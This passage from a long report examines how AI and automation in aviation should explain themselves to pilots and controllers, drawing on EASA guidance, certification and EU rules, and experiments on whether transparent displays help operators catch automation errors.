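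Under Objective EXP-10, the developer should work out how much explanation to give for each output that matters to the user's task. The diversion assistant's map of nearby airports may need none, while its choice of Eastport needs some. The remaining objectives, EXP-11 to EXP-17, cover five attributes.

**Understandability.** EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous. Users should perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of their task, and be able to act on them. "NORTHFIELD UNSUITABLE" would be a poor message because it could refer to the wind, the runway or a closed terminal.

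EASA's EXP-12, which covers relevance, has the most direct link to intervention. An explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests including the system's goal, the assumptions and context of its training, its reasoning in this case, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data.

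In the diversion, the assistant may favor Eastport partly because the airline has spare crews and hotel contracts there. Those are legitimate considerations when both airports are safe, but a pilot should know whether safety or cost decided the choice.

Under EXP-13, an explanation's level of abstraction, or how much detail it gives, should depend on the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the detail where the system allows customization. Designers can also set a default or let the system adapt within fixed limits. A captain might choose short messages before the flight and open the full comparison while circling.

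It would be safer to keep the decisive reason for a recommendation on the screen however much the pilot trusts the assistant, and to let trust affect only the optional detail. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who don't may ask for more. This plausibly describes what users want, but it would be a questionable design rule because it would give the least information to a pilot who had become complacent after hundreds of good recommendations. EASA recognizes elsewhere in the same paper that a useful explanation can lower trust, for instance by warning of a malfunction.

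**Timeliness.** EXP-15 asks the developer to define when each explanation will be available, and EXP-16 requires the system to give more detail on request.

**Validity.** Under EXP-17, the developer should ensure that the explanation is valid, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the output. Suppose the assistant cites Northfield's crosswind but based its recommendation on the airline's costs. The explanation is clear, relevant and prompt, and the crosswind figure is true. But if the wind drops to 10 knots, the pilots will expect the recommendation to change, and it won't. EASA describes ways to show compliance for most of the other attributes, but not for validity.

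### Before, during and after

Some explanation happens before the flight, in training. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn there about how a system works and can later use to interpret its behavior themselves. A pilot who has learned that the assistant always protects the fuel reserve and ignores hospitals can understand "DIVERT EASTPORT" with no further text.

Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners already relies on explanations given in training. A voice orders the pilots to climb or descend without giving reasons, and they obey at once because they have learned how the system works and why hesitation is dangerous. This approach works only if the training exists and stays up to date. The MAX pilots' training had not explained MCAS, and a developer who retrains a machine-learning model may change its behavior in ways that earlier courses did not cover.

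During the flight, EASA distinguishes three times for giving information:

- **Before an action**, if the result will affect the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. The crew should hear about it first, so that they can agree or object and are not startled.
- **During an action**, for strategic information with a long-term effect. Short-term, tactical steps should come before the action, since the user has little time to react to them afterwards.
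- **After an action**, when the moment was too urgent, when the user asks, when the designer wants to update the user's situation awareness or reinforce trust, or for "any justified reason".

In the slow version of the diversion, the pilots get the recommendation and the comparison before they decide. Once they have turned toward Eastport, the assistant reports changes that could affect the plan, such as worsening weather there. After landing, the crew can review the assistant's reasoning and learn when its recommendations are worth following.

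EASA's guidance on urgent moments is not quite consistent. In discussing detail, it recommends concise explanations when time is critical. In discussing timing, it sees "no need or benefit" in explaining in real time during a time-critical situation. The time budget offers a way to decide between them. Suppose that, with thirty seconds left, the pilots need 3 seconds to notice the message, 7 to agree on a decision and 5 to start the turn:

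**30 − (3 + 7 + 5) = 15 seconds left for understanding**

Pilots who have 15 seconds to respond can easily take in a three-word reason. If they had only five seconds, even three words would get in the way, and they would have to rely on their training. A system is therefore justified in giving no reason at the time only when the pilots have no time to use one or no power to reject the action. Even then, they still need the instruction.

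Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, built reading time directly into a design. Their assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway at Alicante, in Spain. They started from a military model with six layers of detail, which take from about ten seconds to more than an hour to absorb, and cut it down to four for tower controllers:

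| Information | When | Target reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of expected traffic | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| New sequence and main reason for the change | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| Data and steps behind the change | During work, on a mouse click | Under 1 minute |
| Log of all changes | After the session | 1 to 5 minutes |

These are the designers' targets, and the early trials used simple prototypes. But the principle applies well to the diversion. The pilots could absorb the second layer within their 15 seconds, while the third would take more than the full 30 seconds.

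The Alicante design also shows how a brief explanation can omit the reason it is meant to give. Venditti and colleagues considered several wordings for telling controllers why an aircraft has its place in the sequence, and chose the simplest, "Expected time to use the runway" followed by a time. The software calculates that time, so controllers see what the software expects but not why. Controllers who know the traffic may be able to work out the reason, but those who can't have to click for more information.

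### More authority, more explanation

How much a system has to explain also depends on how much it does by itself. EASA classifies AI systems by how they divide authority with the user, and its guidance links each class to a need for explanation.

| Level | Role of the system | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | No more than for existing equipment |
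| 1B | Helps the user choose | Assistant that offers the best diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | Decides or acts within a fixed division of tasks | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate, with feedback on what it has done |
| 2B | Shares a goal and adjusts the division of tasks | Virtual copilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Operates independently, and the user can override | One person managing several drones | Enough to override when necessary |
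| 3B | Operates with no user | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

The diversion assistant belongs at Level 1B. If it also loaded the route and set the aircraft up for the new runway, it would move to Level 2A, and the pilots would need to see which steps it had completed. At Level 2B, a pilot could propose Northfield and the system would report the crosswind there. At Level 3A, the aircraft would turn toward Eastport by itself and a person on the ground could stop it.

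A person managing several aircraft has the hardest job, because they may start knowing nothing about the storm or the fuel, which the crew in the cockpit has been watching for half an hour. The explanation has to give them that background as well as the reason, possibly within the same thirty seconds. EASA calls for an "appropriate level of explanation or information" at Level 3A, but that applies to every level, so it gives designers little help.

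Most of this is still years away in the cockpit. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Assistants at Level 1B are much closer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, which the company Kairós Aeroespacial designed to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The system was a finalist in a competition at an EASA conference in September 2026. Kairós intends crews to be able to trace the system's reasoning and to make every decision themselves.

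### Cockpit rules already in force

Two certification rules for large aircraft, each with a European and an American version, already address much of this question. One of them, 25.1302, covers the equipment pilots use in the cockpit. Manufacturers must present information clearly, with precision suited to the task, and make it available in time. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and pilots must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage their mistakes. Europe adopted the rule in 2007 and the United States in 2013, long after the A320's "-33" display entered service.

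Rule 25.1322 covers alerts. An alert has to help the crew identify an abnormal condition and determine what, if anything, to do about it, and it must remain intelligible when several alerts appear together. The rule ranks alerts by urgency:

- A **warning**, in red, calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response.
- A **caution**, in amber or yellow, calls for immediate awareness and a later response.
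- An **advisory** calls for awareness and may call for a later response.

Warnings and cautions must reach the pilot through at least two senses, for example by light and sound. Manufacturers must also minimize false and nuisance alerts. If the rule applied to the diversion assistant's message, the thirty-second version would probably rank as a warning and the twenty-minute version as an advisory, though the recommendation is the same.

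Together, the two rules require a cockpit to show what is happening and help the crew decide what to do. They don't specifically require a system to give reasons for its recommendations, which is the main thing EASA's explainability objectives add. EASA regards 25.1302 as a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. Air traffic controllers have less protection, because the European regulation on air traffic management contains no human factors requirements for equipment design. When a provider changes its systems, the regulation requires a safety assessment that considers people, but not necessarily how well they can use the new display.

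### Rules still in preparation

Concept Paper Issue 02 is guidance, which EASA describes as a first set of usable objectives. Binding rules will come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems at Levels 1 and 2, including their human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, as Ryan reported, EASA had not yet published its responses, and a second proposal was due to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. A company building a diversion assistant could therefore see what EASA was likely to require, but had no final rule to meet.

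On 3 June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 02 covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA (2026), the proposed version adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error).

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarizes the proposal's opening chapters, which keep the distinction between explanations for users and explanations for engineers and investigators. The chapters also introduce two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system takes over the human's monitoring role.

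Remote oversight depends heavily on alerts. If the system doesn't detect its own mistake, it sends no alert, and the supervisor has no reason to look. Under Issue 02's approach to Levels 1 and 2, a user who is following the task might still notice that something is wrong.

### The EU's AI Act

EASA wrote the 2025 proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, a general law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that describe their abilities and limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop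 it.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to aircraft systems only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take the requirements of those articles into account when it makes certain aviation rules. The relevant date for a cockpit assistant is therefore that of EASA's future rules.

The Act's own timetable matters more to supervisors elsewhere, such as those who use AI to run electricity or water supplies. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the two articles to these uses from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

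Delegated oversight may be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which refers to oversight by "natural persons" (human beings). EASA could argue that people still oversee the whole arrangement because they design and approve the monitoring system. But they could not stop a particular flight from diverting to the wrong airport, which is the kind of intervention Article 14 seems intended to cover.

### The American approach

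The FAA has gone into less detail. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favors working within existing aviation safety processes and introducing AI step by step. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before entering service from those that keep learning in use. The roadmap has no counterpart to EASA's list of attributes for an explanation, so an American developer would work mainly from the general rules on cockpit equipment and alerts.

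The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming", though it shares some of this concern. Issue 02 calls a machine's data about its surroundings "situation representation", specifically to avoid crediting the machine with awareness. The difference could affect design, because a pilot who thinks of the assistant as a colleague may expect it to volunteer a doubt, as Norman's imaginary first officer did, when a tool will do that only if someone has designed it to.

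### Who should have the authority?

Pilots' organizations have concerns beyond the wording about explanations. ECA, which represents European pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and it cautioned against rules that might grant AI even limited operational authority. It considers "black box" systems, whose inputs and processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical work. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, also calls for calibrated trust and explainable systems.

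In the same article, EASA described operational explainability as a key way to ensure that users understand a system's limits and can step in safely. This only partly answers the objection, because a diversion assistant could give pilots good reasons even if its own engineers found the network inside it hard to understand. ECA's standard, read strictly, would exclude many systems that EASA's might allow.

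Pilots don't understand the code in today's engine controls either, so their lack of access to an AI's inner workings can't be a reason to reject it. The stronger part of ECA's argument is that somebody must be able to trace a failure and correct it. EASA accepts that engineers and investigators must be able to do this, and requires developers to record data for the purpose. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also acknowledges that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

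### What counts as a good explanation?

EASA's objectives are hard for developers to comply with in practice because they contain few measures. For example, they don't define how clear something must be to count as "clear and unambiguous", or to what share of pilots. The suggested means of compliance for relevance begins by repeating the objective almost word for word. Other parts of the framework present the same difficulty. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA requires developers to define a system's operational domain without further guidance on how to do it.

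*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A good explanation must be correct and must measurably help any representative of the target group understand the matter. To count as correct, it must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. This standard is easier to test in principle, but the developer of a machine-learning assistant may have no such models. Requiring that an explanation help "any representative" is also demanding, since it would fail if it left even one pilot in a hundred confused.

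EASA has some reason to be less exact at this stage, because the same objectives have to serve a pilot who has thirty seconds and a maintenance engineer who has all afternoon. A numerical limit that suited one would be useless for the other. But the developer of each system should then have to propose a measure and defend it. Otherwise, two companies could claim compliance using very different tests.

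*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) illustrates how developers may interpret the objectives. It concerns AI agents that control simulated traffic in a digital copy of British airspace. In its sample explanation, an agent turned aircraft A right because A would have come too close to aircraft B, and it would have done nothing if B had been 10 flight levels (1,000 feet) higher. The second part is especially useful because it gives a controller a specific fact to check. The diversion assistant could similarly report that it would choose Northfield if the crosswind were below 20 knots.

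Under the same framework, evidence of validity is supposed to come from people assessing the agents' planning. Experienced controllers can judge whether a reason makes sense, but a sensible reason may not be the one that produced the action. In the diversion, any pilot would find Northfield's crosswind a convincing reason to avoid it, even if the assistant had rejected Northfield because of cost. To check validity, the developer would have to change the wind in the assistant's input and see whether the recommendation changed as the explanation implied.

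Relevance should be easier to measure, because EASA ties it to a task: judging whether a recommendation is appropriate. A developer could give pilots a mixture of sound and flawed diversions and count how many of each they accept. With invented results for 100 of each:

| Display | Sound recommendations accepted | Flawed recommendations accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90 | 70 | 20 |
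| Explanation A | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| Explanation B | 88 | 25 | 63 |

Explanation A would probably do best in a survey of how much pilots trusted the assistant, since they accepted nearly everything it recommended. But by EASA's definition of relevance, A is worse than no explanation. Explanation B leads pilots to reject two sound recommendations and 45 flawed ones, yet a developer who measured only trust or satisfaction might well choose A.

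## Does more information lead to better interventions?

Researchers have run dozens of experiments comparing displays that show more or less of what the automation is doing and why. Most published results favor showing more, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task. In several experiments, people made better decisions overall but were no better at catching the automation's mistakes.

### What 17 studies found

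For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles and kept 17 experimental studies of safety-critical work. About half were military, and many of those involved managing drones or working alongside a robot. Each study compared a display that showed less with one or more that showed more, and nearly half used Chen's three levels to decide what to add. The results depended on what the participants had to do:

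| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | Better choices in three of the four studies that compared them, no extra workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the automation and step in when needed | 5 | Often better awareness and performance with less workload, but with exceptions |
| Only watch | 6 | No clear pattern |

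The studies in the last row couldn't show much about intervention because their participants had nothing to decide or correct. The other two rows are more encouraging, especially since critics of transparency often worry that it will overload people. Workload rose in only two of the 17 studies, and in one of those the cause was apparently that people had more text to read.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Twelve of the studies used students or other people without relevant expertise, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Only five measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. One study found better awareness when experimenters measured it by freezing the task and questioning participants, but not when participants rated their own awareness afterwards. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that such ratings mainly measure how confident people feel.

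Some results are also hard to classify as good or bad. When airline pilots saw more of the reasoning behind a planner's recommended diversions, they checked the recommendations less, which saves time if the planner is right. In a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara found that the display with the most information did not always produce the best outcome.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

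A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments statistically, which should give a firmer answer than counting successes and failures. Two research groups have done meta-analyses of transparency experiments and reached different conclusions.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) drew on 81 studies. According to the summary in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, improved situation awareness, and made people depend more on the automation.

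However, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who worked with Greg Jamieson at the University of Toronto, reports in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that ten comparable studies gave no basis for concluding that transparency improves performance on average. According to *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), she found 46 eligible experiments, but they differed so much that she compared only those that had changed the same thing. Each of the ten studies tested a display with one additional type of information against the same display without it.

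These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Failing to establish a benefit from ten studies doesn't show that there is none. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet checked for publication bias, which could inflate the estimate in either analysis. Sargent and colleagues had far more data, but they pooled very different kinds of help, including raw data, the automation's confidence in its judgment, and advance instruction in how its algorithm works. Their large average effect therefore doesn't show which kind a designer should provide.

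Even a real average benefit may not be dependable. If the true effect varies from one system to another, then roughly:

**likely range for a new system = average effect ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the true effects**

In an invented example, the average effect is 0.5, conventionally called medium, and the standard deviation is 0.4. The range is then −0.28 to 1.28. Transparency would help on average but worsen performance in about one in nine new systems. A manufacturer therefore has to test its own display, regardless of which meta-analysis it relies on.

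Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning system. They saw its reasons as a graph of the most influential measurements, as decision rules, or as both. She found no evidence that showing the reasons improved their reliance, trust, performance or workload. With so few participants, though, she could easily have missed a modest improvement.

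### Three studies in a nuclear control room

The best evidence from working professionals comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two experiments, the automation ran individual pieces of equipment, and the more transparent displays showed its activity next to the equipment it controlled. Crews also got spoken and written reports of what the automation was doing.

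Van de Merwe and colleagues write that, with these additions, crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more abnormal readings, completed more of their goals and reported less workload. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when the spoken reports included both which equipment had failed and why. This result supports giving reasons, but the crews rated their own awareness, so the improvement may partly reflect greater confidence.

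In the third experiment, the automation started up the whole plant from cold, following the procedures that a crew would normally carry out. Two additional displays showed which step the automation was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Crews with these displays handled disturbances no better than crews who had to infer the automation's progress from the plant's readings. They also noticed fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant less.

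Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which change mattered more. A crew might have benefited from the same information on the displays it already used, or it might have had trouble following such independent automation on any display.

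### Better judgment or more agreement?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a display has improved people's judgment. If the automation is usually right, people can score better simply by agreeing with it more often. Signal detection theory separates the two effects, using two proportions:

- **H** is the share of correct advice that the person accepts.
- **F** is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts.

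The theory then gives one measure of discrimination and one of the tendency to agree:

**discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**tendency to agree: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. A more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree, whether or not the advice is good.

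In the following illustrative example, with invented numbers, a pilot receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Sparse display | Persuasive display | Diagnostic display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Total times the pilot agreed | 72 | 90 | 76 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 6 | 16 |
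| Right decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 82 | 88 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 2.12 |
| Tendency to agree (c) | −0.29 | −1.08 | −0.22 |

With the persuasive display, the pilot makes six more right decisions than with the sparse one, but catches only half as many errors. Discrimination has barely changed. The score improves because the pilot agrees more often with advice that is usually right. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each kind of mistake costs:

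**12 fewer needless overrides ÷ 6 more missed errors = 2**

The persuasive display is worth having only if a missed error is less than twice as harmful as a needless override. That might be true for software that suggests a more economical cruising altitude, but it would not be for a system that could fly the aircraft into the ground.

Agreeing by default can be reasonable. If advice is right 999 times in 1,000 and the pilot has no other information, overruling it makes sense only when a missed error would do about 1,000 times as much harm as a needless override. Agreeing by default becomes dangerous when the pilot keeps doing it despite evidence on the display that a particular recommendation is wrong.

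### When people see the reasons and still miss the errors

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured both effects. In the study, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and route conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time.

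Both versions of the display showed how much weight the adviser gave each factor. The fuller version also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the adviser had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

These are the results for the participants who did not also see the adviser's confidence:

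| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Tendency to agree (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |

The fuller display clearly helped. Participants decided faster, with slightly less effort, and discriminated better between good and bad advice. But they also agreed more readily, and the two effects nearly canceled out when the advice was wrong. Since the adviser was right three times in four, the overall share of right decisions was:

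**less transparency: 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.82**

**more transparency: 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.87**

Almost all of the gain came from accepting more good advice, so the fuller display reduced unnecessary interventions without noticeably reducing missed ones. In 20 practice missions with no adviser, the same participants had chosen correctly 84 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because there were so few practice missions, but it suggests that the adviser with the sparser display helped them little.

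Other experiments have found the same imbalance. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found that a fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 94 percent but did not change the overall share of wrong advice that people rejected. People using the fuller display also rejected a smaller share of wrong advice when the automation was more reliable, which is an example of the automation conundrum in a task lasting a few seconds at a time.

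In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants followed an aid's advice on 71 percent of the trials where it was wrong. An explanation raised their average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they followed the wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling it from correct advice.

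In some of the earlier studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, however, people with fuller displays both accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones. Transparency can therefore help people catch errors, but designers shouldn't assume it does without measuring error detection separately.

### Confidence, choice and reminders

One remedy is for the automation to report its confidence, so that people know when to check more carefully. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave half of their participants this information. The adviser reported that it was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", labels the participants had learned meant 90 and 60 percent.

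Participants paid attention to the labels. When the adviser was labelled highly confident, they accepted 91 percent of its correct advice but rejected only 64 percent of its wrong advice. When it was labelled somewhat confident, they accepted 87 percent of the correct advice and rejected 74 percent of the wrong advice. The gains and losses offset each other, and participants with the labels did no better overall than those without them. A low-confidence label also did not lead people to make better use of the fuller display.

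The label may have failed because it rarely changed the best decision. Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still worth following unless a person has specific evidence against it. The same paper contrasts this result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a system advised pilots about ice on the aircraft. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, and pilots who saw the system's confidence followed less of its wrong advice. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule on average but meant they also rejected the advice that was correct.

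Operators might use information better if they could ask for it when they wanted it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* by letting people choose how much the display showed. More transparency again improved accuracy, but choosing the level worked no better than a fixed setting. Adjustable detail, which EASA encourages, may still be convenient, but the experiment gives no reason to expect people to open the full explanation when they most need it.

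Reminders have done no better. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested feedback that told participants to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. The feedback did not make them more accurate.

Explaining the automation in advance is more promising. Pharmer and colleagues asked 72 psychology students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with advice from an aid that was right 87.5 percent of the time. In an earlier study, people had followed a similar aid only 71 percent of the time. The researchers now told the students beforehand which factors the aid considered, including the rules for which ship should give way. The students followed its advice more often and kept a safer distance. But the researchers had also changed the aid to consider those rules, which it had previously ignored. The students may have followed it more because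 its advice now made more sense, which would support making automation predictable as much as explaining it.

### The US Army study

The most direct challenge to transparency in aviation comes from a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). It tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Working at a desktop computer, each aviator had to respond to warning lights, keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, balance fuel between tanks, and change radio settings on hearing the right call sign, all at the same time.

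Automation could do any of the four jobs about as well as a novice or slightly better. A computer model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks under way. The system tried to take over a job when the estimate rose above an upper limit and to hand one back when the estimate fell below a lower limit.

The researchers varied two features of this arrangement. The "transparent" display had an additional panel showing the estimated workload and the two limits, and gave the aviator some control over how the system made its decisions. The "opaque" display had only the switches for automating each job. With voluntary handoff, a switch changed color to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoff, the system made the change, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. Every aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations, in varying order.

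Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display increased workload, based on a combined score from ten measures on which the display had a large and statistically significant effect (p = .002). They also concluded that voluntary handoff improved situation awareness and trust, and that the best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoff. They recommend this combination as the default for Army aircraft in demanding phases of flight, with fuller information available in training or on request.

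The published averages don't fit the conclusion about displays. These are some of them, with higher scores meaning better performance in every row except workload:

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
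| Workload as aviators rated it, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Understanding of the current situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Prediction of what would happen next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The displays differed reliably on only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights, and the aviators did better on both with the transparent display. Their own ratings of workload hardly changed. The scores for prediction were also much higher with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues write that the opaque display helped aviators predict what would happen next. Only the scores for understanding were better with the opaque display.

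The discrepancy may have arisen when the researchers combined the measures. They reversed the scores for good performance so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, then merged the ten measures with a statistical technique whose results have no natural positive or negative direction. Such a score is easy to read backwards. The published figures don't show whether that happened, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence for hiding information from pilots.

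The paper's evidence for voluntary handoff is stronger, because the averages agree with the conclusion. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the changes themselves, and they did much better on the radio task. Part of the difference in understanding may be trivial, since one question was which jobs had recently been automated, and people are likely to remember switches they have just pressed. Even so, it helps a crew to know which jobs are automated and which are theirs.

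### How much does the Army task resemble flying?

The participants were aviators, and managing radios, fuel and warning lights is part of their work. The desktop task also reproduced the competing demands on attention that make an extra panel a burden. But it left out most of the reasons an explanation is useful.

The four tasks were largely independent. In an aircraft, a wrong height reading can cut the engine power, which changes the speed and, in turn, how the autopilot controls pitch. A pilot who understands one of those links can anticipate the others. A pilot trying to keep a randomly drifting circle on its target has no such links to work out.

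The automation also performed at roughly 80 percent throughout, so the aviators knew it was mediocre and never faced a trusted system that suddenly went wrong. The sessions lasted ten minutes each, with nothing at stake and no physical motion. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and call for tests in better simulators and real aircraft.

The panel's content also matters. It showed aviators why the system had assessed them as needing help, but not whether the automation was working properly. A pilot might reasonably ignore a graph of their own estimated workload and still want to know that the autothrottle is using a height of −8 feet. The experiment compared only having and not having this particular panel, alongside tasks that already demanded constant attention.

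### The first failure

In most of these experiments, the automation failed so often that people expected failures, but supervisors of aircraft and power plants may see a system work perfectly for years before its first serious error.

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes research by Fitri Trapsilawati that came closer to this situation. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was always right for several sessions, then gave an instruction that would steer one aircraft toward another. Half the participants had only the usual radar picture, seen from above. The other half also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights and the aid's recommended path.

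The side view made only a small difference while the aid was working. When the aid first failed, performance dropped sharply among participants without the side view and far less among those who had it. Those with the side view also knew more about the traffic when the researchers questioned them. This is the best support so far for the "free lunch" that van de Merwe and colleagues hoped for.

Unlike most explanations, however, the side view showed where the aircraft were, so participants could see for themselves that the recommended climb led toward another aircraft. It would probably have helped controllers even without an automated aid. The result is therefore better evidence for showing people the facts they need to check a recommendation than for telling them how the automation reached it.

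First failures are also hard to study, because each person can experience only one. The 131 students in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles each received wrong advice 50 times, which gave the researchers about 6,550 decisions to analyze. Trapsilawati's experiment, with 48 participants, produced only 48 first failures. If 18 of 24 people caught the error with one display and 12 of 24 with another, the difference would matter a great deal in practice but would not usually count as statistically significant. This helps explain why researchers know most about repeated failures, which supervisors are least likely to meet.

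### Where more information is likely to help

The case for transparency is strongest when a person must accept or reject a specific proposal and has time to compare it with something else. The case is also good for automation that controls a single piece of equipment, as in the first two nuclear experiments. It is weaker when a person watches a largely independent system carry out a long procedure, because following the system can become a second task that takes attention away from monitoring the plant.

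Designers should also ask which mistake they are trying to prevent. If pilots keep disconnecting an autopilot that is working properly, showing its reasons is a sensible remedy, because the most consistent benefit in the recent experiments is that people accept more good advice. If pilots are missing the autopilot's errors, the same display may not help and could make the problem worse.

Where information appears probably matters as much as its content. The Turkish Airlines crew would have needed only a fraction of a second to read a height of "−8 FT" beside the word "RETARD", but the same figure on a separate page about the autothrottle would have been useless during a landing checklist.

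The time available limits how much extra information can help. Participants in the vehicle experiment took about 11 seconds to reach a correct decision, even though they had only one task and had practiced it many times. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in related experiments, fuller displays still improved accuracy when people were under time pressure or had a second task, without adding to their workload. But those people knew that a decision was coming, while a pilot who has been cruising for six hours first has to notice that one is needed.

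In a failure nobody anticipated, the most useful information is probably whatever the supervisor can check against a source outside the automation. A system working from a false reading can explain its actions logically, and the explanation will sound as convincing as if the reading were true. If the explanation includes the reading, a pilot can check it against another instrument or the view out of the window.

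## Can machine-learning systems explain themselves to pilots and controllers?

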